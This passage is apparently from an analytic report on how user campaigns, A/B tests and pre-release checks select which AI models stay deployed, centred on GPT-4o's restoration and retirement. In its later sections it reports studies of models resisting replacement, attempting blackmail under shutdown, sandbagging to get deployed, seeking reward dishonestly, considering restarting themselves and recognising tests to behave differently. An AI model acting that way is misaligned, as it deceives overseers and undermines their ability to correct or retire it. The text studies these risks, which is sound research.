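Conversations can also run long because something is going wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50 percent longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These messages may not have caused people to keep talking, since people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to invite them. Either way, a test that rewards longer conversations would count many of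 these exchanges as successes.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or distressed people used it more. Even so, a developer can't assume that a chatbot most helps the people who spend the most time with it.

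Serious harm may be too rare to affect an average, though a large company could still detect some of it. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new variant raised this to 0.105 percent, a company would need about 112,000 users in each group to detect the increase with the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but the company would have to look for the signs. In spring 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

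Rarer harms would be hard to detect even in a very large test. If a variant doubled the risk of some disaster from one in a million users to two in a million, detecting the change would require about 24 million people in each group. By then, about 24 more people would have been harmed in the variant's group than in the other.

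## Versions kept in service because users want them

When a company releases a new model, it has to decide whether to keep the old one. Users can influence that decision by protesting or by continuing to choose the old version. In the best-documented case, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it within days and removed it again six months later.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and several other older models. Willison (2025) noted that accounts lost the older models as soon as they got GPT-5. One Reddit user wrote in an angry post that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. The post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, got 10,000 upvotes.

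The next day Sam Altman promised that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o. In a post that Willison reproduced, he added that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to offer older models. Within a week all paying users had GPT-4o back, and TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* reported that a new setting also gave them access to other older models. Altman later told Platformer that OpenAI had "screwed some things up" in the rollout, but that very few people had intense relationships with a particular model.

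Users who selected the restored GPT-4o didn't always get responses from it. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now had the improvements GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until April 3.

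### Why people wanted it back

Three studies sorted posts from the campaign by the reasons people gave. Their categories differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable:

| Study | Posts | Attachment | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito, Japanese posts | 74 | 78% | 1% (comparing performance) |
| Naito, English posts | 76 | 38% | 7% (comparing performance) |
| Lai | 1,482 | 27% | 13% (dependence at work) |
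| Wu | 22,879 that gave a reason | 37% | 11% (personal support and a history of working together) |

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected posts from the first 48 hours and assigned each to one category. Ambiguous posts went into the category with the stronger emotional tone, which probably raised the share classified as attachment.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines nine days of English posts from 381 accounts on X. Nearly half of the posts that mentioned dependence at work also expressed attachment. One creative professional called GPT-4o a business partner and described its sudden removal as a huge blow to the business.

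Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, for the main coding. In a check of 200 posts, a person's labels for the main reasons agreed moderately to well with those from a group of five models.

Attachment was more common than practical use in all three studies, but the two are hard to separate. In Wu's data, 31 percent of the posts that gave a reason mentioned GPT-4o's style or the quality of its responses, which could matter for either companionship or work. Another 28 percent said that no other model was an equal replacement. These posts may also understate practical use, since people who had lost only a useful tool could have switched to another without joining a campaign.

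Some of the anger was about having no choice. Lai found demands about users' rights in 52 percent of posts that used words such as "forced", compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no such language, though the first group had only 31 posts. In Wu's data, requests for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions appeared in more posts than requests to bring back GPT-4o. Keeping both models available for a period might therefore have prevented some of the protest. The size of a protest is a poor measure of a model's quality because it also depends on how the company removed the model.

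### A small group against cost and legal risk

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users is about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal article in To Vima's partner edition, says it could be hundreds of thousands.

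The percentage also understates demand among people who had access to GPT-4o. Only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. If 5 percent of ChatGPT's users had access, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with access. Altman had said that OpenAI would decide how long to keep GPT-4o based on usage, but OpenAI also controlled how easy it was to use.

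A group this small has little effect on the result of an A/B test, but it can have much more influence through written feedback. If 0.1 percent of users send 10 percent of the comments a company reads, they are overrepresented a hundredfold. The people who kept choosing GPT-4o after GPT-5 became the default were probably the most attached to it, so their feedback would have become less and less representative of typical users.

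The campaign succeeded in August but failed in February. In August GPT-4o had only recently stopped being the default, so many more people were used to it, and OpenAI could restore it quickly. By February most of them had switched to other models, and keeping GPT-4o had become riskier. According to To Vima, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that the company was retiring it partly because its potential for harm was hard to contain. Keegan's *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy* adds that a California judge had combined 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from ChatGPT into one case. OpenAI mentioned neither reason in its public announcement.

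The campaign continued after the retirement, but it asked for less. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, a petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures on October 11, 2026, and one asking OpenAI to release the weights for research had only 472. In July a coalition asked for the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least a promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October.

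### What survived

GPT-4o's return gave it about 190 more days in ChatGPT, after 451 days as the default. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* scheduled GPT-4.5 for retirement on June 27, 2026, and the reasoning model o3 for August 26, about 320 and 380 days after GPT-5 arrived. OpenAI described both as having limited usage, so low usage alone doesn't explain why GPT-4o was retired first.

OpenAI is also retiring most of the API versions of GPT-4o, which developers build into their own software. Wu reports that OpenAI removed the version that matched ChatGPT's latest GPT-4o on February 17, 2026, and never offered an unchanging copy of it. The two remaining general-purpose copies date from August and November 2024, and OpenAI plans to shut them down on January 14, 2027.

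GPT-4o's style may outlast the model. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. ChatGPT now has a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational, but less than three weeks later it made the model's tone "more measured and grounded".

A setting that makes the model warmer only for users who choose it reduces the pressure to make the default warmer for everyone, including people who never asked for it. Neither a warmth setting nor a warmer default has to increase sycophancy, but it isn't clear from the published descriptions whether the friendlier versions agree with users more.

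Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users tried to preserve GPT-4o by setting up their own versions through the API and using the original to train them. Such a copy affects other people only if they use it or a developer trains on its output.

### Other routes to survival

Anthropic separates storing a model from keeping it in service. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger behind thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that they had seen nothing comparable from other labs. The policy involves no selection among released models, because it covers all of them, popular or not.

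Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number, so deciding which to keep is a form of selection. Claude Opus 3 was formally retired on January 5, 2026, but paying users can still choose it and developers can request access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that many users loved the model and that researchers found it interesting. The company also praises the model's honesty, so its continued availability doesn't show that users' affection alone is enough to keep a model in service. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

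Business customers get more time than ordinary users. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement, but in its API policy it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. It listed three months' notice for GPT-4o's remaining API copies. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, large organizations can also turn on selected older models in ChatGPT for a limited transition period.

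Many businesses keep using the models they already have. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* summarizes a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Over the previous year, 11 percent of teams had changed providers, 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23 percent had changed nothing. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, which reports a survey by the investment firm a16z, found that older OpenAI models often remained in use because they "work well enough".

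Switching is easier on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that new models gained users quickly and then leveled off within weeks. Many apps used several models at once, so an older version could keep one task after losing the others. *State of AI* (2026), a later study of OpenRouter, found that some early groups of users stayed with a model that suited their needs when it was released, which it calls the "Glass Slipper" effect.

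### When survival rewards substance

Users may stay with a model because it works well, because changing it is expensive, or because they haven't tried anything else. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of API use, suggests that a version that has passed a company's own tests and cost checks can remain the company's standard choice even when stronger versions appear. Such tests can favor models that do the work correctly, since a company can check whether an invoice is correct or a program runs. OpenAI advises developers to compare the outputs, speed and cost of both models on representative requests before they switch.

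If an old model completes 90 percent of a company's tasks and a new one completes 93 percent, detecting the difference with the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power takes about 1,350 tasks per model. Many companies handle that many tasks in a month, and they can count the completed tasks without asking users for their opinions.

Even so, the company might reasonably keep the weaker model. If it has 10,000 tasks a month, the new model would complete 300 more of them. At 5 euros each, those would be worth 1,500 euros a month, so a migration costing 30,000 euros would take 20 months to pay for itself. The new model might be withdrawn before then. GPT-5.1 will have been in OpenAI's API for less than 17 months, from November 2025 to April 2027.

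A company that switches models may also do so for reasons other than performance. In an earlier Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024), organizations moving to a new model cited security and safety (46 percent) and price (44 percent) slightly more often than performance (42 percent). Measuring completed tasks also doesn't help if the company defines success badly. For example, a support chatbot judged by customers' ratings can get good ratings by flattering customers, just as a public chatbot can.

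Individual users' practical demand can also bring a version into a product. In May 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4.1, a coding model previously available only through the API, to ChatGPT "by popular demand". Programmers can test whether its code works, so their demand probably reflected the model's actual quality more than did demand from users who wanted to keep a familiar companion. OpenAI nevertheless removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o.

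### How strong this selection is

User campaigns have probably applied little selection to AI models so far. Each decision to keep or retire a version adds at most one bit of selection, and few cases are known. In August 2025 OpenAI restored older models largely as a group, so the decision did little to select among them.

Keeping an old version in service changes later versions only if developers learn from it. GPT-4o could stay available for years without making its successors any warmer. A few thousand complaints from its users could affect a model that hundreds of millions of people use if they led OpenAI to change what it trained for, but most of that change would come from training or new instructions rather than from keeping GPT-4o in service.

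To find out whether GPT-4o's traits carried over to later models, researchers would need to give the same tests to GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with default settings and in the "Friendly" style. The tests should measure warmth separately from agreement with users' mistakes. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) uses a similar approach to study psychological safety. Users had called GPT-4o's successors cold, but the study did not find a change in empathy.

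A resemblance between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 wouldn't prove inheritance, since OpenAI could have made GPT-5.1 warmer because of its own A/B tests. OpenAI's training records could show whether it used GPT-4o conversations as data or changed its instructions to annotators after the protest. The clearest evidence would come from training two variants, one with feedback from GPT-4o's supporters and one without, and comparing them on the same tests.

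## Whether this selection could favor models that aim to stay deployed

The campaign to keep GPT-4o depended on how its users felt and would have gone the same way whether or not the model had any aim of its own. Like this case, most of the evidence so far concerns the claim that selection favors variants that happen to please people. A stronger claim is that selection favors models that please people in order to be released or kept in service.

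A model that flatters out of habit and one that flatters because it aims to stay deployed could write identical answers during a test. They would behave differently once flattery no longer helped a model stay deployed. If a developer announced that it would reject flattering variants, the first would keep flattering, while the second would become candid and might stop being candid once it concluded that nobody would withdraw it. "Aim" here means only that a model tends to choose actions it predicts will lead to a certain result, whether or not it feels any desire for that result.

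### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed the behavioral selection model to predict which aims an AI will end up with. It treats a network as a collection of patterns that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions expected to bring about a particular outcome, and it gains influence if the behavior it causes leads to its selection.

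To apply the model, one draws a diagram of an action's consequences. In the simplest version, the action earns a reward, the reward strengthens the patterns behind the action, and those patterns influence what the AI does after release. That influence has further consequences, such as money or power for someone. One can then place any goal on the diagram and ask whether pursuing it would also lead to selection.

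Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up, describes three kinds of motivation that do about equally well by this measure. A fitness-seeker pursues selection for its own sake, or something that comes just before it, such as a high reward. A schemer tries to get selected as a means to something that comes later, such as long-term power. The third kind is a set of narrow habits that together earn high scores. A model with any of these motivations might praise the café owner's budget.

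Reward-seekers and deployment influence-seekers are both fitness-seekers. A reward-seeker aims for high reward on its current task, while a deployment influence-seeker aims to be the one doing the work after release, even if that means getting less reward.

All three kinds can behave alike in training, so which one appears must depend on something else. Habits are fast because they require no reasoning about how training works. A single goal may be simpler for a network to represent and is more useful in unfamiliar situations. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which might make schemers more likely, but the number of possible goals is weak evidence unless one knows which ones a network tends to learn.

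Redwood's researchers describe their model as a simplification. It doesn't capture cases where early events decide what a network learns later, such as when a penalty stops the network from ever trying a certain trick again. They also don't expect real AIs to have the motivations that would best get them selected, since many finish training without discovering cheats that would have earned more reward. They later wrote that the model leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own goals, which could matter more than anything in the diagram.

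### Checks before release

Developers test a finished model before release, and if they dislike the results, they change the training and try again. Redwood's researchers call this developer iteration. It is a form of selection, and it can penalize behavior that training rewards. For example, if training rewards cheating on coding tasks and a later check penalizes it, a pure reward-seeker will tend to fail the check.

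One proposed check is an "honest test", in which the developer truthfully offers a model control over its own reward inside a sealed environment. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developer will then refuse to release it. A deployment influence-seeker and most schemers should decline. The test fails if a reward-seeker doesn't believe the offer.

An invented example shows what such checks do to the mix of candidates. Suppose they catch 90 percent of reward-seekers but only 10 percent of variants that aim to be released, and wrongly reject 5 percent of the rest:

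| Kind of variant | Before the checks | After the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | 100 | 10 |
| Aims to be released | 10 | 9 |
| Neither | 890 | about 846 |

The checks reduce the share of variants with either bad aim from 11 to about 2 percent. The share that aims to be released stays at about 1 percent, so these variants go from a tenth of those with a bad aim to nearly half.

The result is worse if training usually goes wrong. With 900 reward-seekers, 10 variants that aim to be released and 90 others, the same checks raise the share of variants that aim to be released from 1 percent to about 5 percent, because they remove so many of the competing variants.

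Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes what it calls a ratchet, in which developers repeatedly find misbehavior and train against it. Each round may produce a well-behaved model or one that hides its misbehavior better. Competition makes the second outcome more likely, because a company that keeps finding problems has to release a visibly flawed model, train harder against the warning signs or fall behind. Redwood recommends using early warnings to justify slower, more careful work, and finding out why a change in training improved the test results. The paper calls its analysis speculative and says much of it might be wrong.

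Fitness-seekers would be safer than schemers in several ways. A reward-seeker cares only about its current task, so it has little reason to cover for other copies of itself, and developers could often easily give it what it wants. These advantages are weakest for a deployment influence-seeker, which has a reason to hide any misbehavior that might get the whole model withdrawn.

This argument applies more directly to safety checks than to votes. Arena's voters aren't looking for bad motives, so votes alone don't favor models that hide them. Hiding them becomes an advantage when a developer wants a model that wins with users and also passes a sycophancy test, because a variant that flatters users but is candid in the test does well on both. Even that variant need not be aiming to stay deployed. If the test consists of factual questions, the model could have learned to correct factual errors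 and praise business plans.

### The argument in numbers

Choosing among N variants can make the released model at most N times as likely to have a given property. If one variant in 1,000 aims to be released, choosing the best of 27 can raise the chance of releasing such a variant from 0.1 percent to at most 2.7 percent, even if that aim always makes a variant win.

A real advantage would probably be smaller. If the aim to stay deployed raises a variant's measured score by one standard deviation, that variant beats all 26 ordinary rivals about 19 percent of the time. The chance of releasing a variant with this aim is then about 0.5 percent, still five times the chance if the release were picked at random.

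These figures are less reassuring if models can inherit the aim from earlier releases. Suppose each release starts from the previous winner, every new variant has another 1-in-1,000 chance of acquiring the aim, and later training never removes it. If a variant with the aim always wins, the chance that the current model has it is about 13 percent after five rounds of 27 variants and 24 percent after ten. With the smaller advantage, it is about 5 percent after ten rounds. Mutation also produced new variants for selection to act on in Eicher's simulation.

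A shared starting model is a bigger problem. If a base model already aims to stay deployed and further training preserves that aim, all 27 variants have it, and the developer will release a model with the aim whichever variant it chooses. Successive releases can also share a base model. In *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, 吕 (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in August 2026, kept its predecessor's base model and gained its new abilities from further training.

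The limit of 2.7 percent still holds if variants resemble each other, but the rate of 1 in 1,000 can be wrong for a particular developer. If one base model in 1,000 has the aim and passes it to every variant, the chance of releasing a model with the aim is 0.1 percent, and selection adds nothing. But a developer has only one base model at a time, and if that model has the aim, so do 100 percent of its variants.

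The rate of 1 in 1,000 is also invented. If one in 20 variants had the aim, choosing among 27 independent variants could raise the chance that the selected model has it from 5 to 75 percent. The calculation puts an upper limit on how likely selection can make a rare aim, but gradient training mostly determines whether the aim is rare.

### Why a habit may be enough

User tests mostly reward ordinary helpfulness and a pleasant manner, and a model can have both without any plan. If two variants give the same answers, the one that aims to be released gets no extra votes for it. Long-term goals are even less connected to the score, because each vote depends on a single answer or conversation. Planning may even lose a model votes if it takes time, since people on Chai had shorter conversations when replies were slower.

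Another obstacle is that developers may withdraw a model once people notice what it is doing. OpenAI withdrew HH, its flattering version of GPT-4o, within days of release. HH is also poor evidence of an aim to stay deployed, since a model that had this aim and understood its situation would have flattered less obviously.

A model able to recognize a test could still do well on all of these points by being helpful to voters, careful in safety checks and moderate in its praise. But that would only match a model with good habits. To be favored, it has to do better, most plausibly when developers introduce a new kind of check. A model that relies on habits may fail the check until developers retrain it, while a model that aims to be released can work out what the check is for.

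Live A/B tests give a model less opportunity to behave well only when it is being tested, because the users and their questions are real. The model has no signs of a test to recognize, so to win it has to please people throughout its ordinary use. Such a test could still miss a model that almost always behaves well but waits for a rare opportunity to misbehave.

### When release or replacement is at stake

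Some models change their behavior when someone tells them that their deployment depends on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. During one such test, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning, "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" These experiments show that models can connect a test result with their release, but not how often they do so when nobody mentions the connection.

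The clearest evidence that training can strengthen a related aim comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the program grading the model's work rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other set implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

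The checkpoints came from a training run of o3 that included no safety training. An earlier checkpoint broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The difference therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning. However, both sets of documents may have made honesty more salient to the model.

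This is evidence of reward-seeking, which is not the same as wanting to be released. Højmark and colleagues say their method can't distinguish models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake from those that seek it to protect some other goal. They also found that models can game more direct tests. When the researchers directly told GPT-5.5 what users and graders preferred, it treated the contrast as a test and sided with the users.

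In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 decisions about whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model judged every case twice, once as the system in service and once as its proposed successor. The researchers counted how often a model chose to keep the old system when it was in that system's role but replace it when it was in the successor's.

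Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 percent of cases. GPT-5.2-Chat did it in 61 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5 percent. In the role of the system in service, models often brought up switching costs that they dismissed in the role of the successor. For the most biased models, the judgments of a neutral version agreed more with those made in the successor role, so most of the bias came from the role of the system in service.

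But the prompt assigned these roles, and a model may argue for its side as an actor or a salesperson would. One non-reasoning model's rate fell from 77 to 32 percent when its prompt included an instruction to accept replacement. A low rate can also be misleading, as in a test with real benchmark results where Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores.

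More dramatic results also have ordinary explanations. In 2025, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 in a fictional scenario that it would be shut down and replaced, and the model attempted blackmail in 96 percent of trials, according to Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026). Anthropic later traced this behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to survive. Migliarini and colleagues also mention a 2025 report of models resisting shutdown, which critics attributed to conflicting instructions.

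A model can also acquire something like an aim to persist as a side effect of learning what it is. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what the model's "I" refers to but expressed no preferences. Models that learned they were their weights became 45 points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights.

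Models that had learned to see themselves as their whole family of versions became 27 points more likely to oppose ending the family, but more willing to give up a single checkpoint. Such a model might accept its own retirement and still try to influence its successor. These results come from multiple-choice scenarios, so they show a stated preference rather than a sustained effort to act on it.

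Evidence from outside designed experiments is scarce and mild. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that read on Slack that a system update would shut down its instance. The model considered setting up an external job to restart itself, then dropped the idea, saved notes for a handover and warned the researcher it was assisting. It may only have been trying to finish its work. An OpenAI safety researcher said this wasn't misalignment in itself, but that preparing for a shutdown could make other incidents worse.

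*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons, without prompting, that training on its answers could shape later models. So far, the goals it tries to protect seem to be the ones its developer intended. A model with other goals could use the same reasoning to pass them on, which would matter most if later versions inherit from earlier ones.

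Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that older Claude models were strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted in an unhealthy way. Anthropic's training could also have changed how they talk about retirement. This trend in what models say doesn't support the idea that selection is making them keener to survive, though a model that hid such an aim would also talk about it less.

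### How well models recognize tests

A model that behaves well only when it matters has to recognize tests, and this ability is improving. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models afterwards whether they had been in a test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 12.5 percent of tests and Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5 percent, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The rate at which the models mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6. Developers who read the models' reasoning for signs of suspicion would therefore have found fewer in Opus 4.6, even though it recognized more tests.

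Models' ability to recognize tests already limits what developers can learn from testing. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 for extreme behavior, including blackmail. Its explanation, which Willison quotes, was that the model had recognized all three scenarios as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model for the same reason.

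A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could not reliably pass a series of tests with a recognition rate of 45.5 percent. If it recognized each test independently, it would recognize all of five tests only about 2 percent of the time. It could behave well whenever it was unsure, but then it would also behave well in much of its ordinary use.

Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39 percent of those where it didn't. The tasks that made it suspicious may also have been more obviously dangerous, which could explain the difference. In one episode, a model guessed that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour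 a liquid as instructed, and poured it.

Combining these methods with votes would test the stronger claim directly. Researchers could train two copies of each finalist on different sets of invented documents. One set would imply that the developer releases flattering models, and the other that it releases candid ones. The difference in how much the two copies flatter would measure how far that finalist adapts its behavior to get released. If finalists with larger differences had also won more votes before this training, selection by votes would favor models that aim to stay deployed. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power would take about 85 finalists, three times as many variants as Meta tested before Llama 4.
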